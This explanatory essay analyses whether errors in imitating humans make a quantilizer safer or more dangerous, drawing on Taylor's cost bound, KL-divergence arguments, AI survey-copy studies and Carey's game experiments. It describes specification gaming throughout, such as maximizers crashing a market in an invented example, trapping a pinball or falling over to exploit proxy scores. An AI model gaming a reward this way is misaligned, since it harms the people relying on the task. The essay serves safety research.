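# Whether Errors in Imitating Humans Make a Quantilizer Safer or More Dangerous

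## What a quantilizer guarantees and what an imitation error changes

A quantilizer is an AI system designed to limit how hard it pushes toward its goal. It scores possible actions, then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of those that a trusted source, usually people, might have taken. An ordinary optimizer would take the highest-scoring action available. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper, "Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization". Taylor also proved a limit on how much more harm a quantilizer can do, on average, than its trusted source.

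The proof covers the actions people would take, with their real probabilities. Nobody knows all those probabilities, so a developer can only approximate them with a model that imitates people, and such models make errors. Some errors take probability away from things people do, while others give probability to things people rarely or never do. Whether the errors make a quantilizer safer or more dangerous depends on which kind they are and where the misplaced probability ends up.

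### Choosing from the top of a human distribution

Taylor was concerned about scores that leave something out. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a program tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A program that simply maximizes profit will cause a crash if doing so makes it more money.

To build a quantilizer for the same task, a designer needs a base distribution, which gives every available action a probability, and a fraction q. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and goes down the list, adding up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. It discards everything below that cut and draws one action from what remains, in proportion to the base probabilities. If the cut falls in the middle of an action, only the part needed to fill up q counts. Here is how that works with invented numbers and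 q = 10%:

| Action | Probability that a human trader takes it | Score (profit) | Hidden cost | Probability that the quantilizer takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the exchange with fake orders and set off a crash | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 1% |
| Back one well-researched company | 9.9% | 12 | 0 | 99% |
| Buy an index fund | 60% | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Leave the money in the bank | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

A maximizer crashes the market every time, the quantilizer once in a hundred decisions, and the human traders once in a thousand. Smaller values of q mean stronger selection. At q = 100% the quantilizer copies the traders, and at q = 0.1% the fake orders fill the whole top fraction, so it behaves just like the maximizer.

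A quantilizer's safety depends heavily on its base distribution. If that distribution gave equal weight to every possible sequence of orders, the top tenth could include many ways to wreck the exchange. MIRI describes a proposal to weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them, which makes the quantilizer a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The score favors more effective plans, and the human weighting favors plans that people might have come up with. For example, a system meant to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. People almost never choose such a plan, so it starts with very little probability, and a quantilizer can multiply that probability only by a limited factor. The same limit applies to the plan of building a separate maximizer and handing it the job. That plan is an old objection to systems that stop at "good enough", since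 delegating to a maximizer would meet almost any threshold.

In a survey of open problems, Taylor et al. (2016) call the choice of base distribution the main problem with quantilizers. The distribution has to be one where a random action is safe and a random action from the top 1% is likely to solve the task. Human behavior is an obvious candidate for a safe distribution, because people have a long record of mostly not causing catastrophes. Taylor et al. also discuss imitating a trusted person as a goal for AI systems in its own right. They argue that if a system did what that person would have done after some thought, the result should be no worse than if the person had had the system's abilities.

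### The cost bound

Write p(a) for the probability that the trusted humans take action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Write c(a) for the cost of the action, meaning the harm that the score does not measure, and E_p[c] for the average cost of what the humans do. The guarantee then takes two lines:

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action a

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ p(a)·c(a)/q = E_p[c]/q

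The first line follows from how the quantilizer chooses actions, which *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out. An action above the cut gets probability p(a)/q, and an action below it gets zero. The action at the cut gets the remaining probability, which is at most its own p(a)/q because the actions down to and including it hold at least q of the human probability. The second line multiplies each side by the cost and sums over all actions.

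A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected harm of its base distribution, and one that chooses from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The example in the table reaches the tenfold limit exactly, with crashes rising from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The scheme is attractive because the limit holds even if the designer does not know what the harms are. No other method of choosing improves on it under the same assumptions. Carey restates Taylor's proof that any strategy confined to actions in the base distribution has a worst case no better than that of some quantilizer. If a strategy might take an action outside the base distribution, its worst case has no limit, because human behavior puts no limit on the harm from something humans never do.

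The bound requires costs to be zero or more, since otherwise the step from the first line to the second fails. Carey shows that a limited amount of hidden benefit only loosens the guarantee. But if hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be unlimited, only copying the demonstrators exactly still carries any guarantee, because a quantilizer throws away most of what people do, and that part may include the benefits that made up for the harms.

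Human expected cost must also be low. If people run a 2% risk of disaster, a bound of 100 times that is 200%, which rules nothing out. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and also in repeated games. Repetition is a problem because, by the first line of the proof, each choice at q = 1% can multiply an action's probability by 100. Two separate choices can therefore make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times likelier than it was among humans. To keep the factor at 100 for the pair, a designer has to rank whole plans and choose once.

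### Putting a model in place of people

All of this assumes that the quantilizer draws from p. Carey, who trained quantilizers on human play in three simple games, points out that such a system can learn only from samples of the base distribution, not from the distribution itself. Taylor et al. asked how to train an imitator with some statistical guarantee that it would give good answers, and they knew of no work that had settled which imitation tasks allow such a guarantee. In one method they consider, a second system tries to tell the imitator's answers from a person's. If the second system can assess grammar but not content, they warn, the imitator learns to write grammatical sentences but isn't trained to make them correct. It would then assign some probability to answers that the person would never have given.

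Let m(a) be the probability that the imitation model assigns to action a. The two-line proof works for m as it did for p, so a quantilizer built on the model has expected cost at most E_m[c]/q. This bound is not much help by itself, because our reason for believing that E_p[c] is small was experience with people, and we have no comparable experience with m.

To get back to something known, split the actions in two. Start with those that humans take at least sometimes. For each of them the model's probability equals the human probability times the probability ratio m(a)/p(a), which is the number of times likelier the imitation makes the action than humans do. Let R be the largest such ratio among the costly actions in this group. Their contribution to E_m[c] is then at most R·E_p[c]. The other actions, which humans never take, form a set A0. They have no finite ratio, since p(a) is zero. All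 one can say is that their contribution is at most m(A0), the total probability that the model gives them, times C, the largest possible cost. Together:

Expected cost ≤ R·E_p[c]/q + m(A0)·C/q

With a perfect imitation, R is 1 and m(A0) is 0, so the bound reduces to Taylor's. If the model takes every costly action less often than humans do and adds no new ones, R falls below 1 and the bound gets tighter. An imitation error can therefore make a quantilizer safer. But the second term contains no human quantity, so the trusted humans' caution does nothing to shrink it.

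R is pessimistic because the real multiplier on the human part of the cost is an average of the ratios, weighted by each action's share of the human expected cost. A huge ratio on an action with a tiny share may do little damage. But nobody knows the shares, and anyone who did could have put the costs into the score.

Suppose that the only cost is a disaster, which counts as 1, and that humans cause it with probability one in a million. At q = 1% the bound for a true human base distribution is one in 10,000. Now suppose that the imitation causes the disaster with probability one in 1,000. The ratio is 1,000 and the bound is one in 10. If the disastrous action also happens to outscore everything else, these figures are the actual probabilities and not just limits:

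| Probability of the harmful action in the base distribution | Quantilizer with q = 10% | q = 1% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | Always |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | Always | Always |

If the model gives the top-scoring harmful action a probability of q or more, that action fills the entire top fraction, so the quantilizer always selects it, even though it chooses at random.

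*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a harmful action can get the highest reward. A text generator has three possible outputs with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature on which the rare output scores very well, and the resulting rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks informative on ordinary samples, but it is highest for the rare output, which is the worst of the three. The example concerns optimization in general, but a quantilizer can be applied to the same numbers. It produces the bad output 4% of the time at q = 50%, 20% of the time at q = 10%, and every time at q = 2%. If careful human writers would have produced that output once in 10,000 tries, the generator produces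 it 200 times as often as they would, and this imitation error uses up the quantilizer's whole safety margin.

### Why good prediction does not rule this out

A model can predict people very well on average and still get the probability of some actions wrong by a factor of 1,000. The usual training method rewards a model for giving high probability to what people did. In the limit, this minimizes the KL divergence from p to m, written KL(p‖m), which is the average of the logarithm of p(a)/m(a) over the actions humans take. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

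Consider a model that behaves like a human 99% of the time and spends the other 1% on things humans never do:

m = 0.99·p + 0.01·(something humans never do)

On every action that humans take, p(a)/m(a) is 1/0.99. The divergence is the logarithm of that number, about 0.01 nats, so the model predicts human actions extremely well. But if the inhuman 1% scores higher than anything humans do, and q = 1%, then the top 1% of the model's distribution is exactly the inhuman part, and the quantilizer takes only inhuman actions.

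Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) give an earlier, more extreme version of this example in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. They mix a good image model with noise so that 99% of the samples are noise. The mixture loses at most ln 100, or about 4.61 nats, of log-likelihood per image. This is a tiny loss for 32 by 32 color images, where the gaps between competing models can be thousands of nats. The loss stays fixed while the log-likelihood grows with the size of the image, and the same arithmetic applies to long texts or long sequences of actions. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) repeats the argument and adds that likelihood therefore makes it hard to distinguish the ways a generative model can fail.

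KL divergence penalizes a model far more for leaving out human actions than for adding inhuman ones. Giving a share ε of the probability to actions humans never take adds −ln(1−ε) to the divergence, which is about 0.11 nats for a tenth of the probability and 0.69 for half of it. Leaving out a human action, however rare, makes the divergence infinite, because the model then gives zero probability to something that does occur. A model that cannot match its data exactly should therefore spread its probability too widely. Theis and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data with several clusters. Minimizing KL divergence gives a fit that covers all the data but also puts a lot of probability on regions where there is none, while two other measures of fit give a distribution that covers only one cluster. The difference disappears with a flexible enough model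 and unlimited data, but data on rare, harmful actions are scarce.

A small KL divergence does limit the opposite error, in which the model makes human actions too rare. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how much of the true distribution falls on answers that a language model makes at least N times too rare. It proves that this share is at most the divergence divided by ln(N/e), even though the divergence is a mean of log ratios and a mean can obscure the tail. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, less than 0.3% of human probability can lie on actions that the model makes 100 or more times rarer. No such limit holds for actions the model makes too common, which is the error a quantilizer's safety depends on. The paper focuses on best-of-N sampling, a close relative of the quantilizer in which a system draws N answers from a model and keeps the best. The chance of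 a given answer is then at most N times its chance under the model, so N plays the part of 1/q. Chen and colleagues also note that in general one cannot estimate either the divergence or the tail from data, since both depend on the unknown true probabilities.

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use a two-action example to show why the direction of the divergence matters. The trusted person never takes one of the actions, the imitation takes it with a small probability, and the agent copies the imitation perfectly. The divergence from the agent to the imitation is then zero and the divergence from the person to the imitation is tiny, but the divergence from the agent to the person is infinite. Cohen and colleagues observe that imitation training typically makes only KL(p‖m) small, and their main theorem extends the concern to agents that maximize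 reward while staying close to an imitation.

Measuring the divergence the other way round, as KL(m‖p), would catch the extreme case, because it becomes infinite if the model gives any probability to an action that humans never take. But it can stay small when the model greatly overestimates the probability of a rare action. Suppose the model raises the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in 1,000 and lowers all other probabilities slightly. KL(m‖p) is then about 0.006 nats and KL(p‖m) about 0.001, while the bound at q = 1% rises from one in 10,000 to one in 10. The guarantee needs a limit on the largest ratio of m to p, which no average can provide.

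Samples from the model reveal an added behavior only if it is common enough to turn up. To be 95% confident that a model causes some harm less than once in a million tries, a tester needs about three million samples with no instance of the harm, and must be able to recognize it. Missing behavior is even harder to detect from samples. Theis and colleagues remark that a model might produce only a small fraction of all plausible images and nobody looking at its output would notice.

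### Removed and added probability

Removed probability is how much less probability the imitation gives an action than humans do, and added probability is how much more. Both distributions sum to one, so the two totals are always equal, and an imitation can't make some actions less likely without making others more likely.

In the trading table, the effect of omitting a harmless action depends on which actions receive its probability. Suppose an imitation of the traders gives no probability to backing a single well-researched company, which leaves 9.9% to reassign. If all of it goes to the index fund, a 10% quantilizer still crashes the market 1% of the time, and earns less the rest of the time. If the model scales up the three remaining actions in proportion, the crash rate rises to 1.11%. If all of it goes to the fake orders, their probability reaches 10% and the quantilizer crashes the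 market every time.

Proportional scaling is the mildest way for a harmful action to gain probability. If a model drops a share r of human behavior and scales up the rest, it multiplies every remaining probability by 1/(1−r). Dropping half doubles those probabilities, and dropping 99% multiplies them by 100, which is as much as a 1% quantilizer can raise them by itself. The quantilizer becomes safer when the imitation drops the harmful action and the freed probability goes to harmless ones. For example, if the model of the traders had dropped the fake orders instead, there would have been no crashes.

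The effect of an imitation error also depends on where the affected actions rank. A quantilizer never takes an action below the cut, so adding probability there does no direct harm and even weakens the selection. If a model puts half of its probability on rambling answers that score badly, the top 1% of its output covers about the top 2% of human answers, and the quantilizer behaves as if q were twice as large.

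To assess any documented imitation error, one therefore has to know which actions the model makes less likely than humans do, which it makes more likely, and the ratio of model probability to human probability for the second group. The ratio is the hardest to find. An experimenter can often count how frequently a model does something odd, but the ratio also depends on how frequently people do it, and for the actions that matter most the human count is usually zero. A count of zero in 1,000 observations is compatible with a true rate of one in 400 or one in a billion.

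An error can also break the guarantee without making anything worse. If a model produces a sound trade that no human has thought of, m(A0) is above zero, and no one could have ruled out an enormous cost beforehand. The human bound no longer holds, but the quantilizer makes a good trade. An error can also make the quantilizer more harmful without breaking the guarantee. Suppose a harmful action that humans take once in a million decisions ranks just below the top 1%, so that a quantilizer on the true human distribution never takes it. An imitation that omits some of the better-scoring harmless actions, and moves their probability to the bottom of the ranking, pulls the harmful action above the cut. With q = 1%, the quantilizer may now take it as often as once in 10,000 decisions, which is still within Taylor's bound.

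## AI copies of survey respondents that vary too little

Surveys are a good place to look for imitation errors because researchers can ask people and a language model imitating them the same question, then compare how often each answer occurs. They usually find that the imitated answers vary less than the human ones, which is called variance compression. The imitation shifts probability from unusual answers to common ones. If the harmful actions in a quantilizer's task are unusual, this error seems to make the quantilizer safer.

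### The mega-study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 preregistered studies of such copies, with 164 outcomes, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to the sharing of false news. The 1,784 American participants had each already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. For each person, the researchers put those answers, about 128,000 characters of text, into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and told it to answer the new questions as that person would. The prompt also told the model to allow for human uncertainty, biases and cognitive limits.

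The copies' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant in 140 of those. The average absolute difference between the copies' mean answer and the human mean was 0.352 human standard deviations across all outcomes. The correlation between people's answers and those of their own copies averaged 0.197, so a copy's score on a question only weakly predicted the score of the person it imitated.

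Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed 133 of the outcomes and found that the median ratio of the copies' standard deviation to the humans' was 0.63. The copies' answers in this analysis were generated at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most likely words. Peng and colleagues used temperature 0.7, which makes word choice more random, for their main results.

The extra information about each person had surprisingly little effect. Peng and colleagues also ran the model with an empty profile to get its default answers. The answers from copies with full profiles differed from these defaults by 17.5% of the response scale on average, and from the real people's answers by 25.2%.

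Peng and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-5, DeepSeek, two Gemini models, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and different temperatures. Accuracy and correlation were modest every time. The best correlation was 0.232, from the original GPT-4.1 at temperature 0. But not every set of copies varied much less than the humans did. By Ahn and colleagues' measure, the fine-tuned model reached 93% of the human spread. They also computed the ratio of the copies' spread to the human spread for copies made by other research groups, and got 0.58 and 0.49 in two datasets but 0.99 for GPT-3 on four political questions.

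The mega-study's other main finding, which Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality, comes from the default set-up. On questions with correct answers, such as how recommendation algorithms work, the copies tended to show perfect knowledge, unlike the people. The copies also gave the textbook answer to questions about quantitative judgement much more often. The human participants showed the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, but the copies did not. The copies' human-like biases sometimes came from the research literature rather than from the participants. Making an option the default changed people's choices about green energy but not organ donation, while it changed the copies' choices about organ donation but not green energy. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the result of the classic organ donation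 experiment in training.

If a share s of people give an answer, that answer can be at most 1/s times as common among copies, since no probability exceeds one. If half of the participants know a fact and every copy does, the probability ratio for the correct answer is 2. If only one participant in fifty knows it, the ratio is 50. The ratio can therefore be large when copies settle on an answer few people would give. This can happen even on questions with no correct answer. For example, almost all the copies reported that their father had only completed high school.

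### From spread and shift to a probability ratio

For answers on a continuous scale, the largest ratio depends on both the spread and the centre. Suppose that human answers follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the imitation's answers follow one with mean d and standard deviation k. The probability ratio at an answer x is then

m(x)/p(x) = (1/k)·exp(x²/2 − (x−d)²/(2k²))

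When k is below 1, the subtracted term grows faster than x²/2 as x moves away from the centre, so the ratio falls to zero in both tails. It peaks at x = d/(1−k²), where it equals

(1/k)·exp(d²/(2(1−k²)))

If the imitation has half the human spread and no shift, the largest ratio is 2. A shift of 0.35 raises it to about 2.2, and a shift of 2 raises it to about 29. When k is above 1, the x²/2 term dominates and the ratio grows without limit in both tails. If the imitation has exactly the human spread but the wrong centre, the ratio grows without limit in the direction of the shift.

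To see what this does to a quantilizer, suppose that the scale measures how much risk a trader takes, that riskier trades always score better, and that any trade more than three standard deviations above the human average endangers the exchange:

| Imitation of the traders | Largest ratio anywhere | Probability of a dangerous trade | Quantilizer with q = 1% makes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 in 740 | 13.5% of the time |
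| Half the spread, no shift | 2 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 time in 10 million |
| Half the spread, shifted by 0.35 | 2.2 | 1 in 17 million | 1 time in 170,000 |
| Half the spread, shifted by 2 | 29 | 1 in 44 | Always |
| 1.2 times the spread, no shift | No limit | 1 in 160 | 62% of the time |

Compression around the human average makes the quantilizer more than a million times safer in this example, but also less useful. The top 1% of the narrow curve starts only 1.16 standard deviations above the human average, a level of risk that about 12% of the traders exceed. The safety gain also depends on the narrow curve being centred near the human average. If the curve sits two standard deviations too high, dangerous trades fill the whole top fraction.

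With the mega-study's typical values of k = 0.63 and d = 0.352, the formula gives a largest ratio of about 1.8. At q = 1%, the cost bound would rise from 100 times the human expected cost to about 180 times. This is a small increase compared with the effect of ratios in the hundreds, which can ruin the guarantee. However, 0.352 is an average over outcomes, and some shifts are much larger. Those few outcomes matter most because the largest ratio grows exponentially with the square of the shift.

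Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, gave a ten-item questionnaire on distrust of the health care system to copies of 500 people from the pool that Peng and colleagues later used, and compared the results with an older survey of 400 jurors in Philadelphia. The copies' answers varied less on all ten items. On the item about receiving high-quality care, where 1 is the most trusting answer and 5 the least, the jurors averaged 2.64 with a standard deviation of 1.10, and the copies averaged 1.42 with a standard deviation of 0.58. The copies' spread was about half the jurors', and their average was 1.1 human standard deviations lower, so the formula gives a ratio of 4.4. For an item about whether the system puts patients' needs first, the ratio is 4.8. Since the jurors were not the people being copied, part of these shifts may be a real difference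 between the two groups.

Survey scales also have ends and only a few points between them, so a normal curve is a rough fit. For the item on quality of care, the ratio can be bounded without the curve. The copies' average of 1.42 requires that at least 57% of them gave the most trusting answer, while the jurors' average and spread imply that at most 32% of jurors did. The ratio for that answer is therefore at least 1.8, whatever the shapes of the two distributions. Wu and colleagues report that the copies generally avoided extreme options, but on this item the shift in their average moved their narrow range of answers to the end of the scale.

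Ahn and colleagues found that the copies' distributions differ in shape from the human ones and are not just narrower versions of them. They squeezed the human answers to each question to match the copies' mean and spread. The skew of the squeezed answers had a correlation of 0.75 with the skew of the original human answers, compared with 0.40 for the copies' answers.

The fine-tuned model in the mega-study shows that a more human spread can come with a larger ratio. Fine-tuning raised the median spread from 63% to 93% of the human one, but it also raised the average gap between the copies' mean answer and the human mean from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. If a human standard deviation is about 26 points, as it was on a related questionnaire that Ahn and colleagues analysed, those gaps are 0.33 and 0.78 standard deviations. The largest ratio is then about 1.7 before fine-tuning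 and about 10 after it. The ratio reaches 10 nearly six standard deviations from the human average, well off the end of the scale. At the end of the scale, it is only about 3 if the human average is in the middle. The survey scale therefore limits the ratio, a protection the quantilizer would not have with an open-ended choice of actions.

### Copies built from interviews

Better information about each person can improve both the spread and the centre of the AI copies' answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for two-hour spoken interviews with an AI interviewer about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. In the current version of the work,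 the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate each person.

On items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, simulations given only demographic facts had 70% of the human spread and an average shift of 0.31 standard deviations. Adding the interviews and the other survey answers raised the spread to 87% and cut the shift to 0.16. By the formula, this lowers the largest ratio from about 1.6 to 1.2. The simulations also became better copies of particular people, matching the person's answer 73% of the time and the answer of a generic simulation with no personal information 64% of the time. In the mega-study, the copies had been closer to the generic answers than to the person's own.

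This is evidence against treating compression as a fixed property of language models. Park and colleagues also report that an older model, GPT-4o, showed little compression even when given only demographic facts. But their survey test was easier than the mega-study in one respect, because the simulations had each person's answers to other questions from the same survey. Park and colleagues suggest that surveys may predict attitudes well because the answers used as input resemble the answers being predicted. Peng and colleagues had used new studies and material because well-known surveys may be in a model's training data.

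The interviews did not help in the economic games, which are closer to what a quantilizer does because players choose actions with consequences. Park and colleagues measured how much closer the average choice was to the most profitable choice than to people's actual choices. The figure was 0.042 for simulated players given demographic facts, 0.043 for those given everything, including the interviews, and 0.013 for the participants themselves. The researchers then fine-tuned an open model on other participants' choices in the same games. The simulated players now contributed too much instead of too little, and nearly all of them made the same choice.

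### Shifts in unpredictable directions

A designer who knew the shift could correct for it. Some of the mega-study's shifts have a pattern. The copies expressed more trust in other people than the participants did, more acceptance of hiring algorithms, and less concern about online advertising that tracks people. But *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites 2025 work by Boelaert and colleagues which found that models have a strong bias on each topic, in a direction that varies unpredictably between topics. Correcting the centre on a new question would therefore require human answers to that question, and there may be none for the dangerous actions that matter most to a quantilizer.

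Suchecki and Florès took 14,000 respondents to a European survey and had two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answer 15 attitude questions from each person's profile, which listed their country, circumstances and personal values. The models' answers had 87% and 62% of the human variance, respectively, but these totals combine two opposite errors. Differences between profiles accounted for 19% of the variance in human answers, while in the models' answers they produced variance equal to 62% of the human total for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Variation among people with similar profiles made up the other 81% of the human variance, but the models' answers had variation of this kind equal to only 26% and 15% of the human total.

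The standard deviation within a profile was therefore about 0.56 and 0.43 times the human one, although Gemini's overall standard deviation was 0.93 times the human one. A model can almost match the spread of a whole population while giving answers that vary too little for each kind of person. The exaggerated differences between profiles also shift the centre of the answers for people with unusual profiles, even when the overall average is right.

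### The right spread for a copy of one person

Most of these figures describe differences between people, so they are the relevant ones if a quantilizer's base distribution is what a random member of a trusted group would do. In that case the low correlation between people and their copies is harmless because, as Ahn and colleagues point out, shuffling the answers among the copies leaves the overall distribution unchanged. But if a designer wants the quantilizer to imitate one trusted person, p is the distribution of what that person might do.

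One person's answers over time should vary less than a crowd's answers. Ahn and colleagues used a survey that had asked the same people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variance in how people differed from the average answer, 61% was stable and 39% changed between the two occasions. The standard deviation of one person's answers over time is thus about 0.62 of the crowd's. The similarity to the mega-study's ratio of 0.63 is a coincidence, because that ratio measures how much copies of different people differ from one another. At temperature 0, a single copy would hardly vary at all.

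Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini each question three times for each of 1,000 profiles. The variance between runs was only 12% of the human variance that the profiles did not explain, or about 10% of the total human variance. Compared with the 39% from the repeated survey, this suggests that a copy's answers have about half the standard deviation of a real person's answers over time. This estimate is rough because the two surveys asked different questions.

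The shift is a bigger problem for a copy of one person than for a copy of a crowd. A person's stable position on a question typically lies 0.78 crowd standard deviations from the average answer. The copy's answer typically lies 0.63 from the average, and the two are only weakly related. The copy therefore misses the person's stable position by about 0.85 crowd standard deviations, or 1.4 of the person's own. If the copy has half the person's spread, the formula gives a largest ratio of about 7. In roughly one case in seven, the miss would exceed two of the person's standard deviations and the ratio would exceed 29. These estimates assume normal curves and combine several datasets, but they suggest that errors that nearly cancel out over a population can be serious for an individual.

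According to one objection from online discussion of quantilizers, a very good predictor of one person in one exact situation would give nearly all of its probability to a single action. The top 1% of that distribution is the same action, so the quantilizer would only copy the person. If the predictor is not that good, the remaining spread in its predictions comes from its own defects, not from variety in what the person might do. A 1% quantilizer may then select only actions produced by those defects, as with the model that was human 99% of the time.

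According to one reply, people often fail to take a good action because they didn't think of it, not because they considered and rejected it. A designer could therefore use the model to predict what a person would do under varied starting conditions. For a choice from a list, the options could be reordered or presented differently. For a physical task, the person could be slightly warmer or colder, or have just thought of a random word. The resulting range of actions would serve as the base distribution. The reply acknowledges that this can go wrong, since changing the temperature slightly, for example, will make someone's decision about wearing a jacket worse. It suggests that different kinds of task may need different variations.

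This proposal gives p a clear meaning even if human behavior is fully predictable, and it is realistic in that people already make decisions in slightly different moods and surroundings. But the imitation must react to small changes as much as the person would. In the mega-study, writing about gratitude or about lacking control changed the copies' reported feelings more than the participants', while instructions to imagine different scenarios affected the copies less. Park and colleagues found that their simulations overstated the effects of experimental treatments by a median factor of 8.2 with demographic facts and 4.9 with interviews and surveys, partly because an effect size is a difference divided by the spread, which was too narrow in the simulations. A copy that underreacts to the varied conditions would still give the quantilizer too little to choose from. One that overreacts could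 vary more than the person, and in the normal model the probability ratio would then be unbounded.

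## Quantilizers trained on human play in three simple games

The survey studies measured how well models imitate people, but none included a quantilizer. Carey built quantilizers in 2019 using recordings of people playing three simple games. Each game had a proxy score, which the systems had access to, and a true score, which measured what the designer wanted.

| Game | Human games recorded | Proxy score | True score | What an agent trained only on the proxy did |
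|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (drive out of a valley) | 901 | Distance to the right at each step | Minus one point per step | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished |
| Hopper (make a one-legged robot hop) | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Length of the game plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points | Points minus a penalty for time the ball spends between the upper-right bumpers | Trapped the ball between those bumpers |

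Carey played the Mountain Car games, recorded the Hopper games with a student volunteer in about four hours, and took the pinball games from a public collection. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded games by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to predict the players' moves in those games. Carey describes the method as using values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but published results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. Carey compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated all the games and with an agent trained by trial and error to maximize the proxy.

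In all three games, the maximizing agent got a high proxy score and a low true score, and the quantilizers beat it on the true score. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 1% also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results when it says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

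Taylor's cost bound applies only to Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the true score is always a penalty. In the other two games, the hidden part can be a bonus or a penalty of any size, so the theory gives no guarantee. The quantilizers did best in one of those two games and failed to beat imitation in Video Pinball.

### What imitation error can and cannot explain

Carey notes that the sample of human games is limited and that the network only approximates the top fraction of that sample, a second source of error that the theory leaves out. But the results also depend on how good the proxy was and how many games passed the filter, and the experiments do not separate these influences.

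In Mountain Car, the proxy score rose as q fell, so the filtering did change how the network played, but the true score did not improve. This suggests that the proxy favored the wrong games. If so, a perfect imitation might have done just as badly.

In Video Pinball, by contrast, the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell. Imitating higher-scoring games ought to give higher scores, so the cause was probably poor imitation or too little data. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, trained plain imitators on the same public collection, also with 380 pinball games. Their best imitator averaged 21,715 points, compared with 22,622 for random moves and 34,880 for the top 5% of human games. If Carey's imitators were similar, they had not learned to play pinball, and we can learn little about quantilizers from the result.

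The success in Hopper also has more than one possible cause. Human players who leaned forward tended to hop well, so the top 1% of games by proxy score were also better games. Hopper also had the most data, so keeping 1% left about 38 games, compared with nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

Hopper also had an unusual imitation error. Carey trained one network for each of the robot's three joints to predict whether the player would push that joint forward, push it backward or leave it alone. During play, the system applied the average of these moves, weighted by their predicted probabilities, instead of drawing one at random. If a network assigned 60% probability to a full push forward and 40% to a full push backward, the joint got a forward push of one-fifth strength every time.

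Averaging removes variety, since the imitator has only one response to any given position. It also adds actions no player could have taken, such as a one-fifth push, because the players' keys gave a full push or none. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) illustrates the problem using a system that learns from example pictures to grab toys. If there are two toys and the demonstrations go for either one, the average can land between them. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), which concerns self-driving cars, notes that a network trained to minimize squared error may instead settle on one of the options. That would remove variety without adding a new action.

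By a strict count, most of the Hopper quantilizer's moves may have been moves humans never make, and the cost bound derived from human play covered none of those. Yet this was the quantilizer that clearly beat imitation. A steady gentle push may move the robot much as rapidly alternating full pushes do, which would make the non-human moves harmless. Averaging "steer left" and "steer right" in front of an obstacle would be much worse, because the result is to steer straight into it.

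### Filtering before or after imitation

Carey filtered the human games and then imitated the ones that were left. The order of these steps matters a great deal for safety, and most discussions of quantilizers built on language models assume the reverse order, in which a designer imitates all human behavior first and then filters the model's output.

Let e be the total added probability in the imitation, compared with whatever it was trained to copy, and let C be the largest possible cost. The exact top fraction of human behavior has an expected cost of at most E_p[c]/q. An imitation of that fraction can add at most e·C. If the imitation comes first, its expected cost before filtering is at most E_p[c] + e·C, and the filter can then multiply all of it by 1/q:

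Filter, then imitate: expected cost ≤ E_p[c]/q + e·C

Imitate, then filter: expected cost ≤ E_p[c]/q + e·C/q

With q = 1% and an imitation error of 0.5%, filtering the human data before imitating it adds at most a 0.5% chance of the worst outcome, while imitating first and then filtering can add 50%. At q = 1%, filtering the output of the model that was human 99% of the time left only inhuman actions. A model trained to imitate the filtered human data, with the same 1% error, would take inhuman actions 1% of the time.

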